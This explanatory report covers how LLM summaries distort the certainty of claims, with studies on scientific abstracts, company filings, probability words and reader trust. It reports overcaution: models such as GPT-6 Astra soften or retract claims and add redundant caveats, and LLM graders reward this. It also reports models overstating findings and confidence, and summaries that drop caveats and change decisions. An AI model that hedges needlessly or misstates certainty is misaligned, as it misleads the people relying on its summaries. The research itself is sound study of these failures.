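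Instructions worked somewhat better than in 2025. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything reduced changes in both directions. Adding an explicit request to preserve certainty made the two about equally common, although about 40 percent of the rewritten sentences still changed. Findings conflict on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0 and recommended it for important work, whereas Belem and colleagues found that this setting made claims firmer.

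Some of the newest models instead state findings more weakly than the evidence supports. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would survive peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 percent of the original claims and retracted another 8 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted almost none. One paper's measurements had confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify research more than others do, but GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

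GPT-6 Astra also added many qualifications that the paragraph did not support when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, but not when it asked only for polishing. In 2025 a request for accuracy led to broader claims, so the effect seems to have reversed. The two results are not strictly comparable, because revising a paragraph is different from summarizing a paper, and a model can add a needless caveat to one sentence while broadening the next.

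Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both considered retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. But of the 60 added qualifications they checked from three models, both considered 36 redundant. In a one-page briefing, redundant caveats take up space and may hide an important one.

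Using an LLM to grade briefings could make this worse. In a test by Liao and colleagues, two LLM reviewers gave the heavily qualified paragraphs higher scores, and removing only the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.8 points out of 10. But the four human readers in a companion test found the qualified versions harder to read.

### Possible causes

Peters and Chin-Yee proposed two main causes for the broadening but tested neither. One is that scientists often generalize beyond their samples, and a model trained on their papers may learn to do the same. The 88 broad abstracts from the general science journals show how common the habit is. But human habits probably don't explain everything. Belem and colleagues found that journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 24 percent of cases, while the five models in their main test changed it in 44 to 75 percent.

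LLMs may also be reinforcing this habit through their training data. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as common. This pattern is consistent with LLMs removing caution from the papers they help to write, and later models will train on those papers.

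The other proposed cause is training on human ratings. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like answers that sound confident and widely useful, the model learns to leave out a finding's limits. The evidence for this is indirect. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that models came to favor firm wording after such training, but it tested question answering, not summarizing.

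Belem and colleagues also tested whether models make a claim firmer when they already "believe" it. They found no meaningful link between a model's stated view of a finding and how the model changed the certainty of its wording.

A general preference for confident answers would not explain why GPT-6 Astra retracts claims. Perhaps newer training rewards caution when a request sounds like a review and confidence otherwise, but Liao and colleagues observed only the models' behavior and could not tell whether this was the cause. A direct test would be to give the same abstracts to one model before and after its training on human preferences and count the broad conclusions each time. Outside researchers could do this because some companies publish both versions of a model.

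## Summaries of company filings: accurate sentences that change the decision

A summary can mislead through its choice of sentences even when every sentence is accurate. Comparing each sentence with the source can catch a change from "was" to "is" but not a misleading selection. Company reports are useful for studying this problem because they mix good news with bad and their readers have to make a definite decision about the shares. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 private investors, nearly half of whom already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information.

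### Four facts about a pump maker

Suppose an investor thinks a pump maker's profit is equally likely to rise or fall next quarter. The company's new report contains four relevant facts, shown here with invented likelihood ratios for the claim that profit will rise.

| Fact in the report | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Sales rose 20 percent | 3 |
| A large chemical company became a customer | 2 |
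| Many buyers ordered early to avoid a price increase | 1/4 |
| The new customer can cancel without paying anything | 1/2 |

A ratio below 1 lowers the odds. Someone who reads the whole report arrives at

1 × 3 × 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.75,

or a 43 percent chance that profit will rise. A summary with only the two favorable facts leads to

1 × 3 × 2 = 6,

which is 86 percent. In ICD 203's terms the judgment has gone from "unlikely" to "very likely", although both sentences in the summary are true and both report something important.

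The early orders have such a low ratio because they explain away the sales figure. Together, the two facts about sales have a ratio of 3 × 1/4, or 3/4, so they are slightly bad news. The new customer and the cancellation clause offset each other exactly (2 × 1/2 = 1). A summary with just the two facts about sales would therefore also lead to 43 percent, and it would be no longer than the misleading one. The misleading summary went wrong because it used the two facts that looked most important on their own.

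### Measuring a changed decision

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how often this happens with real reports. They collected documents from the S&P 100, a group of large US companies, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. These were 300 managers' discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where managers present the results and answer analysts' questions. In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini reduced each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its original length.

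Two other LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then stood in for the investor. Each read either the document or the bullets and gave probabilities for three outcomes in the next quarter: the shares lose more than 5 percent ("bear"), gain more than 5 percent ("bull") or do neither ("neutral"). Their instructions forbade outside knowledge of the company or its share price. The outcome with the highest average probability across three readings of a text counted as the decision.

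A decision flip is a case in which the summary leads to a different decision from the full text, and the flip rate is the share of documents where this happens. Lee and colleagues also calculated the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

*d* = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|).

This is the amount of probability that has moved from one outcome to another. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each shift twice, once for the outcome that lost probability and once for the outcome that gained it. A distance of 0 means the summary did not change the probabilities, and 1 means it moved all of the probability to different outcomes.

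Here are three invented filings, with the probabilities in percent:

| Company | Full text (bear / neutral / bull) | Summary (bear / neutral / bull) | Distance | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10 / 46 / 44 | 10 / 44 / 46 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Brewer | 5 / 20 / 75 | 15 / 35 / 50 | 0.25 | No |
| Cable maker | 20 / 45 / 35 | 10 / 35 / 55 | 0.20 | Yes |

For the cable maker, the sum is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 0.20. The flip rate is two out of three, but the airline's flip is trivial because the decision was almost tied on the full text. The brewer's summary moved the most probability of the three but didn't change the decision. An investor who sizes purchases by the strength of the evidence would have bought much less of the brewer's stock after reading the summary, and the flip rate alone would miss that important difference.

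When the summaries came from a plain request for the 20 most material facts, the decision flipped for 31.5 percent of the filings and 24.9 percent of the earnings calls. Some of these flips reflect random variation in the readers' answers. When the two readers read the full documents again, 7.0 percent of the decisions on filings and 5.7 percent of those on calls changed, so random variation accounts for less than a quarter of the flips. The distances follow a similar pattern, at 0.153 for summarized filings and 0.050 for reread ones.

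The 7.0 percent is an average across two readers. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that one changed about 3 percent of its decisions on rereading the filings and the other about 11 percent. Both changed their decisions on roughly 30 percent of the summaries, so even the less consistent reader changed its decisions far more often with summaries than on rereading the filings.

On 150 of the documents, the researchers varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets. Raising the limit brought the probabilities closer to those from the full text, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading level.

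### Why the caveats disappear

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers used an LLM to split each document into single facts and sort them into headline facts, context facts and boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts, which include caveats, comparisons, causes and offsetting evidence, help the reader interpret a headline. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in their summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost much less context, apparently because the calls are shorter and more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

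The wording of the request probably made the loss worse. It required each bullet to contain "exactly ONE fact or figure" and forbade combining facts. "Sales rose 20 percent, mainly because buyers ordered early" would break that rule, so the model would have to use a second bullet for the explanation and drop some other fact. Most people who ask for a summary don't impose such a rule, so their summaries may keep more context.

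A drop in context doesn't prove that the missing context caused the flips, so Lee and colleagues added omitted context facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision and had the model read them again. This restored the original decision in 37 percent of the filings. But a nearly undecided model may return to its original decision by chance, and any extra text from the filing might help a little, so the researchers also ran two placebo versions that added the same number of facts, either boilerplate or facts picked at random. These restored 16 to 19 percent of the decisions. For earnings calls, the figures were 33 percent with context and 19 to 27 percent with the placebos.

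Adding context worked about twice as well as adding the placebos on filings, which is good evidence that missing context caused some of the flips. But 63 percent of the filings did not recover, so most flips had other causes or needed more than the added facts. The test also favored context, because the LLM that sorted the facts had instructions to ask whether removing a fact would change how the decision model read a headline. The context group therefore consisted of facts already expected to matter. The placebos also don't show whether restoring only the headline results that a summary had missed would have worked just as well.

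Evidence from outside finance suggests that an answer can be short without omitting critical information. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models 100 everyday questions that each required critical information in a good answer, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone asking where to put a generator. Adding one line to the model's memory, saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers", raised the share of answers that lacked a critical item from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78 to 96 percent of the answers that lacked a critical item gave no sign that anything was missing. But with the same preference in memory, Gemini once included the safe distance for the generator in a 23-word answer.

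### Summarizers that lean different ways

Lee and colleagues compared four summarizers on the same documents and found that some moved the reader's judgment of a company toward "bear" while others moved it toward "bull". The companies with the largest shifts also differed from one summarizer to the next. For an investor with a hundred holdings who relies on one summarizer, the errors may therefore lean in one direction, and fewer would cancel out than if summaries changed decisions at random.

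On average, two summarizers led to the same decision for 75 percent of the documents. Some of the disagreement must be noise from the readers, whose single readings of the same document agreed only about 90 percent of the time. The rest is a problem for anyone who relies on a single tool, because its tilt can affect every company in the portfolio in the same direction. Colleagues who use the same tool will share its tilt and may mistake their agreement for confirmation, much as readers did with the repeated reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories.

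### Asking for context, merging and checking

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the flips without making the summaries much longer:

| Method | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarize the document in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Merge two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Ask for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Choose between two summaries after a check | 19.5% | 19.9% |
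| No summary (rereading the full text) | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The simplest remedy, asking for context, produced most of the gain on filings. The model was now asked to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning, and to include caveats when they materially change the interpretation. Summaries of earnings calls had lost little context before the change, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

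The request for context also relaxed the rule of one fact per bullet to one "decision-relevant point". It told the summarizer that another model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullets, and that the bullets should lead to the same judgment as the full text. So the result doesn't show how much a bare request to "keep the caveats" would achieve. An office that knows what a briefing is for can describe the decision in the same way, but this is risky because the summarizer has to judge which conclusion the document supports before it chooses the facts. If it judges wrongly, the reader gets 20 facts selected to support the wrong conclusion.

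Merging two summaries also reduced the flips, though less for filings. The researchers had a model combine the summaries written by GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using cautious wording where they differed. The model never saw the source, so it could soften a disagreement but couldn't check which summary was right.

The most elaborate method does check the source. Two models each write a summary from the prompt that asks for context. An AI agent then looks for claims that appear in only one summary or differ between the two, searches the document for the relevant words and reads the surrounding passages. It must make at least four such checks. It rates each summary on whether it claims more than the source supports and on how much of the important material it covers, then picks one without editing it. In early trials the researchers let the agent edit the summaries, but the edits tended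 to separate facts from their context again.

The agent used this check to choose between two summaries of a Lockheed Martin earnings call. On the call, managers said the company's opportunity in Golden Dome, a US missile defense program, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that the charges they had taken on older programs did not guarantee an end to the problems. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other, which the agent chose, kept both qualifications. The reader model's decision was neutral after the full transcript and after the chosen summary, but bull after the rejected one.

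On average, the check added little benefit beyond the request for context. With Gemini as the reader, it lowered the flip rate by another 1 percentage point on filings and 3.7 points on calls, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. Compared with picking one of the two summaries at random, the check clearly helped only on calls. When the researchers gave Gemini five outcomes to choose from instead of three, the flip rate on filings was 18.7 percent with the request for context alone and 21.3 percent with the full procedure.

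Cost is a weak argument against any of these methods. Plain summaries of all 300 filings cost $6.69, and checked ones cost $9.07, or about 3 cents per filing. A more serious limit is that the agent investigates only disagreements between the two models. If both leave out the pump maker's early orders, the check misses the fact that mattered most. This may partly explain why even the best method flipped nearly three times as many decisions as rereading did.

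### Models in the investor's chair

The study's main weakness is that no human read the summaries. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests against human judgment. A person might know the industry, notice that a sales figure lacks an explanation and look for one, or they might be more easily swayed or barely read the bullets. The measured rates apply when one LLM summarizes for another, as is common in automated systems, but they can't be applied to a fund manager.

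The closest human experiment predates today's LLMs. *Automatic summarization of earnings releases* (Cardinaels, Hollander and White, 2019) compared summaries written by managers with summaries from a program that copies out the sentences most similar to the rest of the text. The fuller 2017 draft, *Automatic Summarization of Corporate Disclosures*, describes three groups who received the same earnings release, one with the managers' summary, one with the program's summary and one with no summary. People who saw the managers' summary valued the shares more highly than either of the other groups did, although everyone could open the full text.

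In the valuation test, selective omission, or at least selective emphasis, changed people's judgments. The researchers also counted words in the releases of 78 large companies and found that the summaries used more positive and fewer negative words than the releases. At the retailer Target, the managers' summary gave little space to a theft of credit card data and to the company's struggling Canadian stores. Of the people who compared it with the release, 35 percent said that important information about these events was missing, compared with 19 percent for the program's summary. The participants in the valuation test were recruited from an online work platform and judged a single anonymous company, so professionals might react less.

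LLM summaries can influence people's decisions too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test in which 70 participants said they would buy a product in 84 percent of cases after reading an LLM's summary of a review, and in 52 percent after reading the review itself. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that drastically changed the review's tone, so the gap doesn't show how much ordinary summaries influence people. Summaries can also affect what people ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) describes a field experiment in which investors received AI summaries of annual reports during conference calls. They asked 46 percent more questions than investors in other companies did, and their questions kept closer to the topics in the summary. So fewer people might have asked about the cancellation clause if the summary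 had omitted it.

### Is the full text the right yardstick?

Counting flips as errors assumes that the decision based on the full document should be preserved. That would be reasonable if the reader weighed the whole document properly, but an LLM may not. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a disclosure of a risk, such as a large legal settlement, for each of 12 US companies and inserted it into a filing. They measured how much the disclosure raised a model's probability of selling the shares, compared with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Then they lengthened the filing with unrelated material.

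In a filing of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the disclosure raised the main model's sell probability by 3.2 percentage points. The effect became too small to distinguish from noise between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model could still find the disclosure for all 12 companies when asked, but its judgment no longer reflected the disclosure. Liu and Liu saw the same pattern when they removed real disclosures from 20 complete annual reports. With more capable models, the effect persisted in longer filings.

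The filings that Lee and colleagues used were probably near the lower end of that range. A summary of about 250 words was about 4 percent of a filing's length, which implies filings of around 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens. Their reader models were not the ones that Liu and Liu tested, so we don't know whether the models overlooked anything in the filings. But if a reader model misses the cancellation clause in the middle of the pump maker's report, and a good summary gives that clause its own bullet, the decision might change for the better. That change would still be counted as a flip in the study.

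Summaries don't reliably fix this problem either. When Liu and Liu had the model summarize a filing in chunks and decide from its notes, the disclosure lost its influence even at 2,000 tokens, because the notes left it out. Restating the disclosure's key facts just before the decision, with the full filing still available, raised its effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points, compared with 3.2 points in the short filing. The restatement may have overcorrected, since nobody has established which of these is the right response to one paragraph about a settlement.

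Two comparisons avoid this problem by checking decisions against what later happened. Lee and colleagues tested their methods in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, measuring how well the predicted ranking of companies matched the ranking of their actual returns. The match with checked summaries was 8.3 percent better than with the original documents and 23.8 percent better than with plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries did about 13 percent worse than the originals. So the dec isions that plain summaries changed probably got worse on balance, while some of those that checked summaries changed may have improved. The evidence is thin because it covers only three quarters and the researchers report neither the underlying correlations nor confidence intervals. Several of the researchers also work for financial or AI companies.

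LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes the other comparison, in which Alex Kim and colleagues had people predict the next year's earnings from either raw transcripts of earnings calls or AI summaries written for their level of knowledge. Summaries made forecasts 18 percent more accurate for financially sophisticated participants and 7 percent more accurate for the others. For a hurried person who only half reads the transcript, the summary was the better source, but that is a low standard of comparison. The result doesn't conflict with the high flip rates, because a summary can lose important caveats and still be more useful than a transcript read badly.

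The definition of a faithful summary therefore needs to specify a "careful reader", because a single pass by an LLM, or by a tired investor, only approximates what someone would believe after reading the document attentively. A flip is best treated as a reason to open the source and find the fact responsible, as in the test that put facts back. That fact will sometimes be a caveat that the summary lost and sometimes one that the reader of the full text missed.

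A summary can have a low flip rate and still leave out facts that readers need. The one-line summary "The evidence is mixed" would preserve every neutral decision but give an investor nothing to check. Even a good set of 20 bullets preserves only the decision that somebody tested. A pension trustee who uses the pump maker's summary to judge whether the company can repay its loans needs different facts, and a test based on next quarter's share price would not show that they were missing.

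## Experiments on readers: probability words, confident tone and order

In most of the tests on company filings, one LLM read what another had written. People may form different beliefs than an LLM does from the same text. A summary can use the word "likely" exactly as its source did and still mislead readers who take it to mean something else. A fluent explanation can also reassure readers more than the evidence should.

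### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

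Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 (odds of 1/4) to 80 to 20 (odds of 4). Moving a reader from the lowest answer to the highest would take two independent reports, each four times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not. Kent was most shaken that people who had worked on the sentence together had failed to understand one another.

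He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to 11 expressions, but dropped that list because its distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify. The second version had five steps: "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent), "probably not" (30), "chances about even" (50), "probable" (75) and "almost certain" (93), each with a margin of error. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it.

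Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by his colleague Wark, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, but the agencies have since adopted a table much like his, which appears in ICD 203.

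### Words, numbers or both

Psychologists have since tested whether such tables work. In one experiment, about 1,200 adults in the United States and Canada read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. They first saw NATO's table of probability words, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. The forecast then used the word, the numerical range or both, and participants estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. Among those who had seen the full table, the results were:

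| What the forecast contained | Best estimates inside NATO's range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% |
| Range only | 69% |

With the word alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent. Almost a quarter of that group answered exactly 50, perhaps to mean "don't know", but the word-only group did worse even when those people were excluded. Participants who reopened the table before answering interpreted the words better, but still not as well as people who had the numbers in the sentence. Some of Kent's supporters wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate, and this result suggests that doing so would have helped only a little.

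Putting the numbers beside the words also worked better in earlier experiments with sentences from climate reports, including one in 24 countries and 17 languages, and in one that used the US intelligence table. Writing "likely (55–80%)" takes only a few extra characters, so it is one of the easiest ways to improve a briefing. The improvement is partial, since about three in ten people gave an estimate outside the range shown on their screen. The participants were members of the public reading a single sentence. Those who were better with numbers followed the table more closely, and officials who use it every week might do better still.

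Numbers may also work better than words when one person passes a message to another, as every briefing does. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell messages from official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy, and concluded that numbers are more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias.

Probability words can imply a recommendation as well as a likelihood. "There is some chance that the dam will hold" and "It is doubtful that the dam will hold" could both mean 30 percent, but the first sounds like advice to wait and the second like advice to leave. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey these implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. A decision-maker who wants a judgment without an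 implicit recommendation should therefore ask for a number.

That matters most when the writer has a stake in the decision. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose their language strategically when they wanted to persuade. In one, academic researchers described the size of effects in economics papers to government policymakers.

Fear of looking foolish is a poor reason to avoid numbers, at least for forecasts of unlikely events. In the experiments by Collins and Mandel, forecasters who had judged an event unlikely kept more credibility after it happened if they had used a number rather than words. When such forecasts turned out right, those who had used words were seen as more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

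### The numbers LLMs attach to probability words

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, showed that language models still struggled with probability words. Recent models interpret them much more as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

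The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did to the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Kent wanted to keep this word free of odds, and people have long disagreed about what it means, with some taking it as almost no chance and others as about an even chance. Readers therefore learn very little from a briefing that calls an attack "possible", whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

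Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described that number, and then asked separately what number the word represented. A model that always answered 50 in the last step would be wrong by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
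| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |

The small, cheap models that an office might choose for summarizing thousands of pages can be much less reliable with probability words than large models.

Petridis and colleagues infer from the higher numbers that readers will underestimate the risk when a model writes "side effects are unlikely". This would follow if models chose words by the same scale they use to interpret them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested word choice and found the opposite tendency. It gave nine models simulated predictions, each a list of 100 probabilities for an event such as a flood, and had them pick one of seven likelihood words. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, judged against ranges from experts on risk and climate. The tendency was negligible for GPT-5.4, the largest model, whose words were off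 by only 8 percentage points on average. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points.

The two tests compared models against different standards, and the human averages in the first are decades old, so the direction of the error is uncertain. Neither test put the words in a real document, where a model's other information can affect how it interprets them. Earlier research cited by Petridis and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same word when it describes a statement they already treat as true, a tendency that is much weaker in people.

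### Does "likely" stay "likely" in a summary?

No published test appears to track how often a fixed probability term such as "likely" changes between a source and its summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for grading summaries that covers whether "likely", "possible" and "certain" match the source. An agency could run the test in an afternoon by summarizing a few hundred old reports and counting how often a term moves to a different band in the agency's own table of probability terms. The count would include "likely" becoming "possible" but leave out harmless changes such as "likely" becoming "probable".

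The closest evidence concerns the general level of certainty. Belem and colleagues found that, when rewriting scientific findings, four of their five main models made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain ones firmer, but weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. A decision-maker is therefore most likely to get a distorted version of the least certain claims.

Repeated rewriting can add to the damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports five times, each time working from its own last version. After one round, 20 percent of the sentences had become firmer, and after five rounds, 40 percent had, so the first round added as much as the next four combined. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. Field reports go through two rounds of rewriting when they are condensed into daily summaries and then into a weekly one.

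People do not fully agree on which of two texts sounds more certain. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people make this judgment, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is another argument for stating probabilities as numbers, since readers can see whether a percentage has changed without judging how certain the wording sounds.

Summaries of speech also lose conversational hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed much of the speakers' hesitation. Formal hedges increased, but by less than the conversational ones fell. If the same happens with meetings and interviews, an engineer's "well, I suppose it should hold, more or less" may reach a minister as "the bridge should hold".

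### What a confident explanation does

Readers of an AI answer have to judge from its prose how much to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Participants read answers that models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generation had given to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

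They used two measures. The first is calibration: of all the answers that someone rates at 80 percent, about 80 percent should be right. To measure the error, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps:

error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|.

In an invented example, a reader gives 60 answers a 90 percent chance of being right, and 45 of them (75 percent) are. The reader gives another 40 answers a 60 percent chance, and 22 of them (55 percent) are right. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. People's error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much.

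The second measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored about 0.6. The internal confidence was thus a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

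In a second experiment, people saw a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a short explanation, or a long one of roughly 60 to 120 words. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length can therefore inflate confidence without any overstated wording, much as the familiar report format did in the Chinese ship case. The models are old, and newer ones may write explanations that give readers more to check, but the result depends as much on readers, who have not changed.

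Tone can also help readers judge how far to trust an answer. People trusted answers less when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better on both measures. This simulation used existing responses and did not test a system that adjusts its own tone. Knowing that an answer was doubtful also did not help participants find the right one, and their own answers were no more accurate.

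Participants chose the model's answer as their own in 82 percent of the multiple-choice cases. Deferring was a reasonable policy for them, because most knew little about the subjects. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Deferring would be a worse policy for a specialist who can see where the explanation goes wrong. Agreement with an AI system is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance unless we know how well the reader could have answered alone.

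### Reading the summary first

Decision-makers usually receive a briefing before the documents it summarizes, if they receive the documents at all. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether that order matters. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer opinion followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so a summary could agree with the reviews or contradict them.

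Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every step. The regression results imply that the AI summary moved an average rating in its own direction by these amounts:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Position mattered a great deal for negative summaries and little for positive ones. People who have just read a seller's description may already think well of the product, so a negative summary can change their opinion more than a positive one can. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

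Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a first impression limits how much later information changes a judgment. Part of the effect could also arise without anchoring, because someone who has read the reviews should learn little from a summary that repeats them. A summary read second would then have a small effect even on a sensible reader. Comparing the final ratings of people who saw the same texts in opposite orders would help separate the two explanations, but the main analysis measures how much each text changed people's ratings when they read it. It is encouraging that reviews could still correct a first impression, but this only helps people who go on to read them. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links.

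Participants also underestimated the summaries. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5 percent. Participants were ranking helpfulness rather than influence, so some may have known what had moved them. Still, readers who say they don't take much notice of the AI summary may be wrong, so an office cannot rely on such assurances when deciding whether its briefings need checking.

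Buying a dog leash for a friend is very different from approving a military operation. Trained analysts might resist a summary's influence better because they know the subject, or rely on it more because they have many others to read in little time. The result still gives some support to hiding an AI draft until the analyst has written one, an idea prompted by the CIA's plan for AI coworkers.

### Could AI state the probabilities itself?

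The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the optimistic case that AI could end the confusion over probability words by giving numbers and keeping them current. It proposes recording analysts' judgments, such as how reliable a source is and how much weight a report deserves, as structured data. An AI system would then use that record to state probabilities and update them as news arrives. Readers could ask for the latest figure instead of waiting for the next report.

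This would fix several of the problems above. "Serious possibility" could not mean 20 percent to one reader and 80 percent to another. Readers would also see changes that a word like "unlikely" can hide. And the agency could find out how good its forecasts are by keeping each one exactly as the analyst made it and scoring it later.

Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a port closes in five months out of ten. A forecaster who says 50 percent every month is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80 percent in five of the months, four of which have a closure, and 20 percent in the other five, one of which does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, and is far more useful to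 a shipping company. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is useful, because anyone who knows the average closure rate can achieve it.

The article was written by people who build such systems and so have an interest in the idea, but it acknowledges that the design does not itself make analysts more accurate and does not yet have a long track record. The writers leave the judgment to people because they do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

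The evidence on models supports part of the optimists' case. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured was informative even in models that are now obsolete. But a model's written confidence can differ from that internal figure. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were.

In their own test, the newer models were better at expressing likelihood than uncertainty. Each model had to choose a word for how likely an outcome was and one of seven terms for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". This is close to the distinction that ICD 203 draws between likelihood and analytic confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the terms in the right order and using all of them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37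 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Nearly all the models fell back on "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain".

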